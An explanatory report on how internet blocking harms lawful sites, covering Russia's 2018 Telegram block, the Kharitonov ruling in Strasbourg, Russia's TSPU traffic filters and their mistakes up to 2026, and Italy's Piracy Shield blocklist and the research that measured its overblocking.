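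Many services unrelated to Telegram stopped working. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) collected reports of trouble with Viber and Skype, the PlayStation Network, smart televisions, cinema tickets and about two dozen news sites in the Udmurtia region. Lokshina (2018), who directed Human Rights Watch's work on Russia, could not open Amazon, Google Search or her airline's check-in page in Moscow.

Some of the harm spread through components that other services relied on. The Russian Association of Motor Insurers sold online policies through a site that used reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. When reCAPTCHA failed, the association's sales on 23 April fell to a quarter of their usual level. The video site Coub switched off its spam protection for the same reason, and thousands of fake accounts reportedly signed up. Some dental scanners stopped working because they could not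 reach the cloud servers that checked their licences. Dentists had no reason to connect this failure with the blocking of Telegram, and a list of blocked websites would not have included the scanners.

Meduza could not confirm that the blocks caused each failure, and Roskomnadzor denied that they had. But the regulator's head, Alexander Zharov, admitted to the newspaper Izvestia on 18 April that it had shut down entire networks, some with over half a million addresses that "law-abiding companies" were using. Individual reports may be wrong, but there is little serious doubt that the blocks caused collateral damage.

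Telegram stayed available throughout because it needed only a few working addresses at any time and could rent new ones quickly. Roskomnadzor had to find and block all of them, and each address range it blocked cut off more unrelated services. On 26 April the regulator was still trying to persuade Amazon and Google to cooperate, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018).

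The regulator released most of the ranges within a year. On 24 April 2019 the register still listed 39 ranges containing 735,232 addresses, less than 5% of the 16 million, and at least seven of those ranges belonged to Telegram. Roskomnadzor dropped the ban in June 2020. By then the state was already installing its TSPU filters, and the Anti-Corruption Foundation regards the failed 2018 block as a major reason for them.

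### Yıldırım and Kharitonov in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights had first ruled on collateral blocking in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). In 2009 a Turkish criminal court wanted to block one website it considered insulting to the memory of Atatürk. The site was on Google Sites, a free hosting service, and the telecoms authority said it could block the site only by blocking the whole service, which the court agreed to. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic site, although it was not accused of any wrongdoing.

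The European Court found a breach of the right to freedom of expression. Turkish law did not allow blocking a whole service over one site on it, and the Turkish courts had neither looked for a narrower measure nor weighed the effect on other users. The judges wanted strict legal limits on the scope of such bans and effective review by a court.

Kharitonov relied on this ruling in Moscow and lost twice. The courts held that Roskomnadzor had acted within its powers and did not consider how the block had affected his site. The Constitutional Court told him to take the matter up with his hosting company. Roskomnadzor had already lifted the block in March 2013, after about three months.

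In Strasbourg the Russian government argued that Kharitonov could have published elsewhere, or sued his hosting company or an internet provider. It also said the law did not oblige Roskomnadzor to notify the owners of neighbouring sites, who could check the register themselves. The court rejected this defence in June 2020. It found that Kharitonov could not have foreseen or prevented the block, because he had no control over a stranger's website or an American company's response to a Russian order. It said an agency that blocks illegal material must make sure the measure "strictly targets the illegal content". The court awarded him €10,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs.

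The judgment does not lay down a detailed procedure, but it lists what was missing:

- notice to the people whose sites a block was likely to affect
- approval by a court or another independent body
- an assessment of the block's side effects before it began
- access to the decision and the reasons for it

The court also found that Kharitonov had no effective remedy because, although he could sue, the Russian judges would not examine whether the block's effects on his site were lawful and proportionate.

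The court thought an assessment would have been easy, because common lookup tools can list the sites at an address. The Austrian commission later heard expert evidence that no such list can be complete. But even a partial list would have been enough to show Roskomnadzor that the cannabis tales site shared its address with other sites, though it could not have identified every owner who needed notice.

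Three of the seven judges agreed with the outcome but thought that the Information Act already forbade what Roskomnadzor had done, so the regulator and the courts could comply by changing their practice. The majority found the Act itself too vague, so the Russian parliament would have to amend it. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, summarises three other judgments from the same day, which dealt with blocks on whole sites over a single page or file and with blocks on entire media outlets.

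### After Russia left the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, which the European Court of Human Rights belongs to, expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The European Convention on Human Rights stopped binding Russia on 16 September 2022. The court can still rule on events before that date, but a Russian whose site was blocked later cannot bring a case there.

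In June 2022 Russia passed a law against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March of that year. The law does not cover the Kharitonov judgment, which became final in November 2020, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers is still responsible for supervising that judgment's execution. But Russia no longer cooperates with the committee, which has no practical way to secure the amendment that the majority called for.

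Russian authorities restricted 571,000 websites in 2023 and 523,000 in 2024, according to an analysis of Roskomsvoboda's data cited by The Moscow Times (2025). They restored access to about 374,000 in 2023 but only 107,000 in 2024. These totals do not separate mistakes from deliberate blocks, and many entries are probably copies of gambling sites that nobody tried to get unblocked. Still, the owner of a wrongly blocked site now has to rely on Roskomnadzor or the Russian courts, which in Kharitonov's case never considered the harm to his site.

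## Russia's state-controlled traffic filters (TSPU), 2019 to 2026

Under the register system, Roskomnadzor kept the list and thousands of providers enforced it, each in its own way. Since 2019 providers have also had to install filters that Roskomnadzor controls. The regulator can use these to block a service that is not on the register, so the owner has no entry to look up. A mistaken rule can affect the customers of many providers at once.

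### The 2019 law

Russia's "sovereign internet" law took effect on 1 November 2019, the year after the failed attempt to block Telegram. According to Meduza (2026), it led to a control centre under Roskomnadzor and required every telecoms operator to install devices called TSPU, a Russian abbreviation for "technical means of countering threats", officially threats to the stability, security and integrity of the Russian internet. The Russian company RDP.RU makes the devices, and operators get them free, with instructions on where to install them.

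In March 2026 the independent news outlet Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting providers whose traffic bypassed the TSPU filters. According to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), a Roskomnadzor monitoring centre checked whether a blocked site, usually YouTube, opened on a provider's network without leaving a record on the TSPU. The courts fined the provider in every case where Mediazona could find a verdict.

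### How the devices block a connection

*TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) was the first study devoted to these devices. The researchers ran their tests on home internet connections in Moscow, St Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk because the machines they rented in Russian data centres showed little sign of filtering. Providers also run their own filters, so the researchers attributed a block to the TSPU only if it looked the same on all three connections.

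A TSPU sits directly in the path of traffic. China's filter reads passing traffic and injects forged messages, but a TSPU can also discard or rewrite packets. It tracks each connection, including which side opened it, and acts only on those opened from inside Russia. A site owner testing from abroad will therefore usually find nothing wrong. When the TSPU blocked the Google Play app store, a research platform that tests for censorship remotely could not detect the block, while more than 70% of OONI's tests inside Russia showed an anomaly.

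The site name in the SNI field triggers most blocks. If the name is on its list, the TSPU usually replaces the server's reply with a message that ends the connection. For a few names, including Google Play, it lets another five to eight packets through and then silently discards the rest, so a page may start to load and then hang. The devices also block by IP address, dropping everything a Russian user sends to a blocked address.

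The third trigger is QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic that many browsers and large sites use alongside the older one. In early March 2022 the researchers found the TSPU recognising QUIC by the packet's size and a few bytes that give the protocol's version. It then dropped the whole connection whichever site the user wanted, so it blocked lawful traffic along with forbidden traffic. Browsers usually fall back to the older protocol, so many people may not have noticed.

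Heitmann and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the later history of QUIC filtering from Russian forum posts and Cloudflare's traffic data. According to a summary of their paper by Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, QUIC traffic from Russia to Cloudflare fell by 46% within days. Sometime between May 2022 and July 2023, the filter switched to blocking QUIC only for particular site names.

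### Blocking without a register entry

Xue and colleagues tested whether the TSPU blocked 11,325 domains, most of them among the world's most popular, and a random sample of 10,000 domains added to the register since January 2022. Most of the popular domains that only the TSPU blocked were not on the register. They included Google services, news sites, pornography sites and tools for getting round censorship. Several blocked IP addresses, some belonging to Google services, were also not on the register.

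The TSPU blocked the same 9,655 domains from the register sample on all three connections. Two of the providers' own resolvers showed a warning page for only 1,302 and 3,943 of these domains because they were slow to pick up new entries. The TSPU thus removes most of the variation between providers that Ramesh and colleagues had found, including the variation that used to limit the effect of a mistake.

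### One million endpoints in 650 networks

Three home connections cannot show how widely the devices are installed, so Xue and colleagues tested for them from abroad by sending packets in pieces. A TSPU holds the pieces of a packet until all of them have arrived, and it accepts at most 45. A machine that answers a packet sent in 45 pieces but not one sent in 46 is therefore probably behind a TSPU. Other equipment has different limits, such as 64 on an ordinary Linux machine. In a sample of a million US machines, only 0.7% responded this way.

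In April 2022 the researchers tested about 4 million endpoints (combinations of an IP address and a port) in 4,986 Russian networks. The quirk appeared at 1,013,600 of them, about 25%, in 650 networks. If Russian machines gave false alarms as often as the US sample, about 28,000 of those results, or less than 3%, would be mistakes.

The real number was probably higher. The test can't find a device that receives only outgoing traffic, or one behind the equipment that lets many customers share an address, where Roskomnadzor recommends installing the devices. In more than 69% of the cases the researchers traced, the device was within two network hops of the endpoint. China's filter is mostly near the country's borders and main exchanges, but Russia's is close to people's homes, so it can also inspect traffic between two people in Russia.

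Some TSPU devices see only one direction of a connection, because outgoing and incoming packets often take different routes. Such a device may mistake a connection opened from abroad for one opened in Russia and block it. Some small providers have no TSPU of their own, and their traffic passes through one at a larger company such as Rostelecom, the state-controlled operator, so a fault there also affects the small providers' customers.

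### March 2021: a four-character rule

On 10 March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the TSPU devices to slow down Twitter, which had not deleted posts that the regulator wanted removed. One of the targets was t.co, the domain Twitter uses for shortened links. The rule was written as \*t.co\*, where each asterisk stands for any text or none. It therefore matched every domain containing those four characters in a row, including any .com domain whose name ends in t, such as microsoft.com and reddit.com.

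Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, found that the devices discarded packets above a limit of 130 to 150 kilobits per second. At that speed, their 383 KB test image takes more than 20 seconds to arrive. A slow page is harder to recognise as censorship than a blocked one, since congestion also slows pages. A Russian researcher known as ValdikSS worked out the throttling rule and published it on the first day.

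Roskomnadzor took more than 24 hours to correct the t.co rule, then announced that the throttling of Twitter was working as expected. Xue and colleagues found other loose patterns that lasted longer. For example, until about the start of April the devices slowed any domain ending in twitter.com, including the invented throttletwitter.com. The researchers scanned the 100,000 most popular domains under the corrected t.co rule, so their results do not show how many sites the original rule affected.

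The equipment also failed that month. The provider OBIT had an outage and, according to a press report the researchers cite, had to take the TSPU devices out of the traffic path to restore service. A provider that did this in 2026 would risk a fine.

### June 2025: Cloudflare's sites stop at 16 KB

On 9 June 2025, websites behind Cloudflare's delivery network stopped loading properly in Russia. Cloudflare's statement, *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* (Tremante and Starzak), reports that users could load only the first 16 KB of any file. The text and code of heise online's home page come to 118 KB, according to its article *The 16-Kbyte trick*, so a Russian reader would get about a seventh of that. Mediazona described the limit on 19 June in *The 16‑kilobyte curtain. How Russia’s new data‑capping censorship is throttling Cloudflare* (2025), and its follow-up,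 *The 16‑kilobyte curtain, confirmed. Cloudflare accuses Russia of throttling its traffic* (2025), added that the limit applied to all the main web protocols.

Cloudflare measured packet loss of 70–80% on its traffic to Russia. Tremante and Starzak acknowledge that this alone does not prove throttling, since another large failure could cause it. They also found that browsers reported a sharp rise in connections that ended abnormally, and that many connections failed after the first few packets of data, about where a 16 KB limit would cut them off.

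Cloudflare blames local providers and names five, including Rostelecom and the mobile operators MTS and Megafon. It doesn't mention the TSPU, but it places the interference inside providers' networks and close to users, where the 2022 study by Xue and colleagues found most TSPU devices. Competing companies seem unlikely to have all adopted such an odd limit without central direction.

The throttling was almost certainly deliberate. Cloudflare received no explanation from the Russian authorities, but its network had long carried many of the sites on Russia's register. The throttling also caused collateral damage on a very large scale to lawful sites on the same network, including those of Russian businesses that used Cloudflare for protection against attacks. According to Cloudflare's statement, the hosting companies Hetzner, DigitalOcean and OVH had similar trouble. In March 2026, Xynou of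 the measurement project OONI was still describing downloads in Russia that broke off after 16 to 20 KB.

### 3 April 2026: the bank outage

At about 10 a.m. on Friday 3 April 2026, customers of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, began reporting that they could not pay or transfer money. Customers of VTB, T-Bank, Alfa-Bank and Gazprombank also had trouble. The Record's *Major outage hits Russian banking apps, metro payments across regions* reports that Moscow metro turnstiles rejected bank cards, so staff let passengers through for free. Sberbank announced by noon that it had restored its services, according to The Moscow Times' *Mass Outage Hits Sberbank and Other Major Russian Lenders* (2026).

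Several Russian media outlets suspected the filters. Forbes Russia quoted two people in the cybersecurity and telecoms industries who thought that the TSPU devices had accumulated more blocking rules than they could process and had failed under the load. According to www1.ru (2026), which summarised the Forbes report, one of them was relying on indirect evidence and had no data from inside the network. The Telegram channel Mash said instead that the regulator had blocked IP addresses that the banks' own systems used. The next day Natalia Kasperskaya, a co-founder of the security company Kaspersky Lab, blamed Roskomnadzor's campaign against VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another server, often abroad.

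The other explanation is a fault inside Sberbank. The central bank's payment card system attributed the disruption to a "technical failure at one of the banks", and officials reportedly told Kasperskaya that the bank was Sberbank. The newspaper Kommersant also blamed Sberbank's payment services, though it suggested, according to The Kyiv Independent, that customers' use of VPNs may have "complicated" the problem. Sberbank processes card payments for more shops than any other Russian bank, so a failure there would also affect people who bank elsewhere.

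The public evidence makes the internal fault the more likely cause. Other banks said their own systems were working normally and warned of difficulties with cards from other banks, as would be expected if the main payment processor had failed. An overloaded filter should also have disrupted a lot of traffic unrelated to banking, but most reports from that morning concern payments. The filtering explanation fits the timing, since Roskomnadzor was tightening its blocks on Telegram and VPNs that week. NV's *Payments fail, cash dries up as outage cripples Russia’s biggest banks* also quotes T-Bank as blaming "external factors", although a fault at Sberbank would be external to T-Bank too. Sberbank never disclosed the cause, and nobody has published technical data from the filters or the banks that could settle the question.

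By the following Monday most of the articles that linked the outage to blocking had disappeared. Independent Russian media reported that Roskomnadzor had demanded their removal. In August a Moscow court fined the owners of two Telegram news channels 30,000 rubles each for posts that named a mistaken block as a possible cause. According to SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site on computer security, Roskomnadzor regarded such posts as an attempt to destabilise the country, but it gave the court a letter in which one of its own officials wrote that the agency did not know what had caused the outage. Removing an article does not show that it was right, but it makes a real filtering error much harder to establish, since users and outside experts often supply the evidence, as they did with the t.co rule.

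Ordinary network faults can look like filtering errors to customers. In early August 2026, large Russian sites and banking apps briefly failed again, and the technology news site CNews (2026) traced the problem to Rostelecom's network.

### June and July 2026: a Russian host loses traffic

Selectel is a Russian hosting company, the kind of business that Russian policy is supposed to favour over Cloudflare. On 5 June 2026 it opened an entry titled *Resource availability issue* (2026) in its public incident log. Customers' sites had become partly unreachable over secure connections. Selectel had ruled out a fault in its own network and gave the "alleged reason" as new filtering rules affecting the routes to its data centres.

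Some customers had regained access by 9 June, but the company was still dealing with the problem on 18 June. It now blamed deep packet inspection equipment at the backbone operators and described the impact as widespread. It closed the incident, which is listed in the log as "minor", on 15 July, 40 days after opening it.

Selectel had a reason to blame someone else, and it did not publish its measurements. Still, a Russian company gains little by blaming state-mandated filters without good grounds, especially two months after Roskomnadzor demanded that media withdraw similar claims about the banks. The symptoms also fit Selectel's explanation, since connections between its own machines worked normally and the trouble affected secure web traffic, which the TSPU inspects for site names.

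### How ordinary traffic comes to look like a VPN

Most of the errors reported in 2026 involve VPNs. A VPN encrypts its traffic, so a filter cannot read which sites the customer visits and has to rely on the traffic's outward features. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026), the TSPU have been able to detect VLESS since December 2025. VLESS is a protocol that disguises VPN traffic as ordinary secure web traffic. If the disguise is good, a rule that catches VLESS will tend to catch some ordinary traffic as well. Lolita Piven, a Russian IT specialist quoted in the article, describes ordinary traffic being restricted when it behaves like blocked traffic.

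A filter could treat many simultaneous connections from one customer to one foreign address as a sign of a VPN, because a VPN sends all of a user's traffic through one server, while normal browsing connects to many. But an office whose 50 employees share an internet address and use the same foreign cloud service looks much the same, and so does a program that opens dozens of parallel connections to download a large file. Long-lasting connections and a steady two-way flow of data are equally ambiguous, because video calls and online games produce them too.

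In spring 2026 the digital ministry also told more than 20 large companies, including Sberbank, Yandex and the online marketplaces Ozon and Wildberries, to refuse customers who used a VPN. According to Mediazona, the ministry sent them a manual with instructions to first compare each customer's IP address with databases of Russian and blacklisted addresses. They should block the customer if the address appears to be outside Russia or is on the blacklist, or if the customer's apparent country changes often. The rule on foreign addresses would block a Russian on holiday in Turkey, and the rule on changing countries might block a lorry driver who crosses several borders a week.

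The manual addresses one kind of false positive, the blocking of people who use a company VPN to work from home. It proposes a list of approved corporate VPNs. Companies are to check whether the use falls within working hours and, in doubtful cases, to check the customer's location by GPS and mobile phone masts. This would reduce wrongful blocks but greatly increase surveillance of the people who are least suspect.

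A VPN filter can block a lot of lawful traffic even if most of the connections it flags are VPNs, as may be the case in Russia, where VPNs are common. If a provider's customers open 900,000 ordinary connections to foreign servers in an hour, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them cuts off 9,000.

Many of the VPN connections that the filter correctly flags are also lawful, because using a VPN is not in itself illegal in Russia. A 2017 law lets Roskomnadzor have a VPN service blocked if the service refuses to keep its users away from banned sites. The filter can't detect from the shape of the traffic whether a service has complied.

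### Machine learning, money and capacity

Little is publicly known about machine learning in the TSPU. In April 2026 www1.ru ran the headline "RKN will force AI to filter Internet traffic" (RKN is Roskomnadzor). Six months later Alexey Amelkin, the head of an association of telecoms operators, still described AI in the devices as only a possibility, telling Forbes Russia that it would cost money as well if the TSPU "start using AI". The errors known so far can be explained without machine learning. The t.co mistake came from a badly written text pattern, and the QUIC block came from a rule about packet size and a few bytes.

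A trained classifier would make some mistakes harder to find. ValdikSS could work out the t.co rule by testing which domain names were slow, and Roskomnadzor could repair it by deleting two asterisks. If a model flags a bank's connection because of the combined effect of hundreds of small features, there is no single faulty line to correct. An engineer would have to exempt the bank's address or retrain the model, and neither step would help the next service whose traffic looks similar.

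Russia's draft budget sets aside nearly 60 billion rubles over three years for the system that includes the TSPU, up from 32 billion in a plan from two years earlier, according to Meduza's *Russia to double spending on internet traffic blocking and filtering* (2026). The government has not explained the increase. Experts cited in the article point to growing traffic, more expensive memory chips and sanctions, so part of the extra money will only cover higher prices for the same filtering. Some will also go toward TSPU devices in the occupied parts of Ukraine, which do not have them yet.

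In March 2026 Kommersant reported a plan to raise the capacity of the TSPU two and a half times by 2030, to 954 terabits per second. One of its sources said the devices could not always handle the current volume of traffic, so blocked sites sometimes became accessible. In the Forbes account of the bank outage, overload instead cut off lawful traffic. Both can happen because an overloaded device in the traffic path may either let packets through unchecked or drop them. More capacity should reduce both problems, but it would also allow more filtering rules.

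bne IntelliNews reports that a filtering test at a main communications hub in Novosibirsk slowed nearly all traffic there in April 2026, and that a broken fibre cable nearby made the slowdown worse.

### Approved-site lists

During mobile internet shutdowns, Russia uses an allowlist instead of a blocklist, so only approved services are supposed to keep working. Since 2025 the authorities have regularly cut mobile data, officially to protect against Ukrainian drones. The shutdowns have affected cities far from the front and lasted nearly three weeks in central Moscow in March 2026. The allowlist, which Russians call the "white list", began in September 2025 with 57 websites, including the government services portal, the state news agency RIA Novosti, the social network VKontakte, large online marketplaces and the state-backed messenger Max. Officials later added regional government sites,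 a taxi service and a weather app.

An approved list blocks every lawful site that officials don't think to include, whereas a blocklist affects lawful sites only when an official makes a mistake. Under the approved list, people in Rostov-on-Don couldn't order taxis or track buses, according to Mediazona's interviews, and a teenager in Bryansk, near the Ukrainian border, reported that most shops there had stopped taking cards.

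The list also gives the state leverage over companies. In February 2026 the news outlet RBC reported that the FSB, Russia's security service, had demanded that several large banks install SORM, equipment that gives it access to stored communications. Banks that refused lost their place on the list. In July the St Petersburg news site Fontanka (2026) reported that Sberbank and other large banks were missing from it. The digital ministry threatened to remove online companies too if they let in customers who used VPNs. A company removed from the list would lose its mobile customers during every shutdown, which is far worse than losing one sale by mistakenly turning away a legitimate customer. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to refuse anyone who might be using a VPN.

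### Asking for a filter error to be corrected

Owners of wrongly filtered services have no formal procedure comparable even to the register's. They may not learn of the block, because tests from abroad do not trigger it and Roskomnadzor does not have to publish an entry. Even if they do, the provider cannot change the rules on the TSPU device. Cloudflare could only advise its customers to ask "Russian entities" to lift the throttling.

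Selectel's advice to customers is the most detailed account of what a company can try. If a site fails on only one provider's network, the customer should contact that provider. If it fails everywhere, the customer should collect diagnostic data and send it to Selectel, which was in contact with the network operators and the authorities. Customers can apparently also ask for an IP address to be exempted from filtering. Selectel told them they did not have to identify the device responsible, which an ordinary business could hardly know. The log mentions no deadline for an answer and no compensation.

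A large company with technical staff and contacts in Moscow can deal with this. A small business is most likely to get help when a better-known company has the same problem. The t.co rule stopped affecting Microsoft and Reddit about a day after it took effect, by which time the press and Russian activists had already drawn attention to it. The August 2026 fines make drawing such attention riskier for anyone publishing in Russia.

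Businesses have complained about the cost of the blocks and shutdowns. One estimate put the cost to employers in April 2026 at up to 500 billion rubles. OSW (2026), a research centre funded by the Polish government, wrote that month that President Putin had so far ignored the complaints.

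## Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy lets private companies add entries to a national blocklist. When a pirate site streams a live football match, the league or broadcaster that owns the rights reports the site's domain names and IP addresses to a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers have 30 minutes to block them. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the platform but examines an entry only if someone complains. The list is secret, like the rules in Russia's TSPU filters, but Italian providers receive it and do the blocking themselves. Researchers have used a leaked copy to estimate how many lawful sites the list blocks.

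### From a ticket to a block

Both chambers of the Italian parliament passed Law 93/2023 unanimously in July 2023. SP Tech, an Italian IT firm closely associated with the intellectual property law firm Studio Previti, donated the platform to AGCOM, according to *90th Minute*, a 2025 study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, led by the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Writing for Cloudflare in *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell say that Studio Previti represents Serie A, Italy's top football league, which benefits directly from the blocks.

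The European Commission's *Comunicazione della Commissione* (2025) reproduces Italy's answers to the Commission's questions and describes the blocking procedure. A rights holder first asks AGCOM for an urgent order against a pirate service. AGCOM can issue it through a shortened procedure without hearing the other side, and the order also covers any future domain name or IP address that gives access to the same streams. The rights holder can then ask providers to block additional names and addresses by filing a ticket on the platform, without a new order.

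For each item, the rights holder must supply evidence that the piracy is happening now and that the item is used mainly for piracy. When registering, it must also give AGCOM a technical report on how it collects such evidence. Software checks that the ticket is complete and correctly formatted, and compares the items with whitelists of resources that nobody may block, such as government sites and the providers' own network equipment. If the ticket passes, the platform validates it automatically and makes the items available to providers, each of which has built its own system to fetch them.

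The platform stores the evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the provider assesses it before the block. Software can detect a missing file, but it probably can't tell whether a file proves anything. The law makes the rights holder responsible for the ticket's accuracy, and a rights holder that notices its own mistake can withdraw the ticket within 24 hours.

Italy defends the 30-minute deadline by citing a 2021 European Parliament resolution, which found that illegal sports streams do the most harm in their first 30 minutes online. A judge could not rule on each new address in that time. Even with this deadline, a pirate stream that a league reports at kick-off can run for the first third of the match.

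Sommese and colleagues counted 3,782 tickets between 2 February 2024 and 4 June 2025, 68% of them on weekends. On an average day, rights holders added 87 domain names and 22 IP addresses.

Piracy Shield's blocks remain in place after a match ends. AGCOM's first draft of the rules, in 2023, would have limited each block to the duration of the broadcast. Most respondents to its public consultation objected that court-ordered blocks were permanent, that temporary blocks would complicate the work of rights holders and providers, and that sites with proven piracy deserved no such leniency. AGCOM dropped the time limit. Some providers had warned as early as 2022 that blocked addresses might later pass to lawful users, and this happened. Dropping the limit seems to have caused much of the long-lasting damage that researchers later found.

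### The October 2024 amendment

According to *Corriere legislativo n. 30*, a bulletin of the police union SIAP, the original law allowed AGCOM to block only IP addresses "univocamente" (solely) intended for illegal activity. In October 2024 parliament replaced that word with "prevalentemente" (predominantly). The change lets AGCOM order providers to block an address shared by, for example, six pirate sites and four lawful ones, cutting off all ten.

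The law doesn't define "predominant". One pirate stream that shares an address with a thousand small shops is a tiny minority of the sites, but it could account for most of the traffic during a match. AGCOM's guidance tells rights holders to judge each case by proportionality and reasonableness, to ask the regulator when in doubt, and not to report resources with a high risk of overblocking, such as delivery networks, VPNs and cloud storage. This is good advice, but only the rights holder applies it, and it wants the stream blocked while the match is still on. The rights holder also can't know everything that shares an address, and the Austrian regulator's expert thought a full list impossible.

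The amendment also extended the duty to block to VPN services and public DNS resolvers "wherever resident and wherever located". French broadcasters had to take resolver operators to court, whereas the Italian law covers all resolver operators at once. By mid-2025, Google's resolver was the only one Sommese and colleagues knew to be complying.

Rights holders in other fields have joined too. In 2025, AGCOM extended Piracy Shield from live sport to other live broadcasts, including film premieres and television series. Its *Determina 14/26/DDA* (2026) deals with a request the International Olympic Committee filed on 28 January 2026, shortly before the Winter Olympics in Italy.

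### Two mistaken tickets

In February 2024, the platform's first month, a ticket listed an IP address belonging to Cloudflare's delivery network. Providers blocked it, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. The block probably happened later in the month than 1 February, the date Sommese and colleagues give, because the platform started work that day and their data begin on 2 February. According to Nemeroff and Terrell, the affected sites included Ukrainian government sites for schools and scientific research, and the sites of small European charities that run social programmes for women and children.

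The pirate site may well have been at that address, and the ticket may have contained genuine evidence of it. But so many lawful sites shared the address that it would have failed even the later, looser test of being used "predominantly" for piracy. Checking who owned the address would have been enough to prevent the block. At the time, the platform had no procedure for unblocking anything.

In the other incident, at 18:56 on Saturday 19 October 2024, a rights holder reported the domain name drive.usercontent.google.com, which Google uses to deliver files for Google Drive and YouTube. Providers blocked it, and both services failed across Italy for several hours. Cached false DNS answers prolonged the disruption through the next day, after the block had ended. Nemeroff and Terrell put the Google Drive outage at more than 12 hours and mention students and professionals who could not access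 their files.

A DNS block is usually precise, but this one affected millions of people's files because they share one host name. The rights holder may have found a pirated file or a link to a stream there, but it listed the entire storage service. AGCOM's whitelists evidently did not include the service, although it is one of the best-known in the world. Danish police had accidentally put Google on a blocklist 12 years earlier, yet the Italian software still accepted a Google address for blocking.

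In a less visible case, a rights holder reported a Google address that Telecom Italia, the country's former monopoly operator, used to show customers the page explaining that Piracy Shield had blocked a site. The system blocked this page until providers removed the address from the list.

Sommese and colleagues also warn that an attacker with a rights holder's login could file tickets against hospitals' or banks' systems, which providers would then block within half an hour. Whitelists offer some protection, but operators of critical services often don't know all the outside systems their services depend on, so nobody can write a complete whitelist.

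### How researchers reconstructed the list

AGCOM refused repeated freedom-of-information requests for the list, with little or no explanation, according to *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, a summary by Prado, who co-authored the Twente study. Since 2025, AGCOM has had a web page where anyone can check a single address or name. Infotech, a small Italian provider, runs a similar page and also publishes the tickets with the last parts of each address and name hidden.

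From October 2024, an anonymous account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, published and regularly updated what looked like the full blocklist. A note on the page described the data as random and not real. By 4 June 2025, the list contained 10,918 IP addresses and about 42,650 domain names.

The researchers checked whether the leak was genuine by looking up its entries on the official pages of AGCOM and Infotech. AGCOM's page has a CAPTCHA, so they entered 7,624 addresses by hand, covering all blocks up to early February 2025. The two pages agreed except in a few cases where AGCOM showed an address as not blocked and Infotech showed a block that had ended, so the researchers used Infotech's page for the remaining entries. The confirmed entries included over 99% of the addresses and 94% of the domain names that Infotech counted as blocked on 4 June 2025. This is strong evidence that the leak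 is genuine, even though its source is anonymous.

Providers had by then unblocked 56% of the domain names but only 1.4% of the IP addresses. The platform could originally hold 18,000 of each. The names reached that limit within six months, so AGCOM released old ones to make room, not because that many had been found innocent. The rights holders requested the releases and picked entries that were no longer active. The addresses never reached their limit, so there was no reason to clear them out, although blocking an address is much more likely to affect unrelated sites.

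Under the October 2024 amendment, AGCOM can order the release of entries at least six months old when providers' systems reach capacity or when rights holders ask. As providers expand their systems, old entries can stay on the blocklist longer.

### 510 unrelated websites

To find sites that had been blocked by accident, Sommese and colleagues searched for other domain names that used the blocked addresses. They took records for about 262 million domain names from OpenINTEL, a project that looks up a large part of the world's domain names every day, and added a one-off lookup of 1.8 billion host names that had received security certificates since January 2024. They counted a name as affected if it pointed to a blocked address for its website, its mail or its own DNS servers, and excluded every name that rights holders had reported.

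This gave 7,114 names on 4 June 2025. For 6,712, all the relevant addresses were on the blocklist, and for the other 402 only some were. When the researchers requested a web page from each name, 1,931 returned a response. They opened these pages one by one and found 510 websites unrelated to streaming and 617 related to it. They could not classify the other 804 because the page was empty, for sale or closed to visitors.

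The count of 510 sites is the best supported and the lowest plausible. It includes hotels, restaurants, company profiles and personal pages. Nineteen Albanian sites were unreachable because they shared one address at a hosting company. Nine of the 510 were Italian, among them the sites of a car mechanic, a nunnery, an accountant and several shops. An Italian marketing company was completely unreachable online from Italy, where most of its customers presumably live.

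Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 sites, and three of those addresses affected more than 60 sites each. The other two sites depended on a domain name that was on the list. About 1.2% of the blocked addresses therefore caused nearly all of the confirmed damage, and the researchers found no lawful website affected by the great majority. Most address blocks probably affected only servers that carried pirate streams or nothing at all, which counts in AGCOM's favour. But because the damage was so concentrated, checking each address for lawful sites before blocking it, even imperfectly, could have prevented much of the harm while leaving few pirate streams unblocked.

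The researchers found another 7,742 names that a block had affected at some time since February 2024 but no longer did, usually because the site had moved. Of those that still answered, they identified 665 as unrelated to streaming.

On average, affected names stayed blocked in Italy for about 320 of the 488 days the study covered, nearly two-thirds of the system's life up to that point. Vitale (2026), in *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri*, applies this figure to the 510 lawful sites, but it appears to be an average over all affected names, including dead ones and undeclared pirate sites. The average for the lawful sites could be shorter, since the owner of a busy site who notices the block would tend to move it sooner. It could also be longer, since the 510 were still blocked when the count ended.

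### Blocked addresses with new tenants

Many of these sites had taken over IP addresses that pirate sites used earlier, without ever sharing a server with them. Companies that own more IP addresses than they need lease them out, usually in blocks of 256, and hosting companies pass single addresses from one customer to the next. Pirate streaming sites rent an address, use it until providers block it and then move, but the address stays on the blocklist.

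At least 24% of the blocked addresses were on lease when providers blocked them. Another 453 addresses, or 4%, were leased only after the block, and 451 of these were still on the list in June 2025. With help from IPXO, a broker for leased addresses, the researchers found 1,012 addresses on its marketplace that providers were still blocking. Of these, 250 had already gone to a different company. The new tenants had paid for addresses that did not work in Italy and had no reason to suspect a problem.

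Blocks on domain names become outdated in the same way. Of the names still on the list, 119 had expired and been registered by new owners since they were blocked. German students found similar expired domains on the CUII's list.

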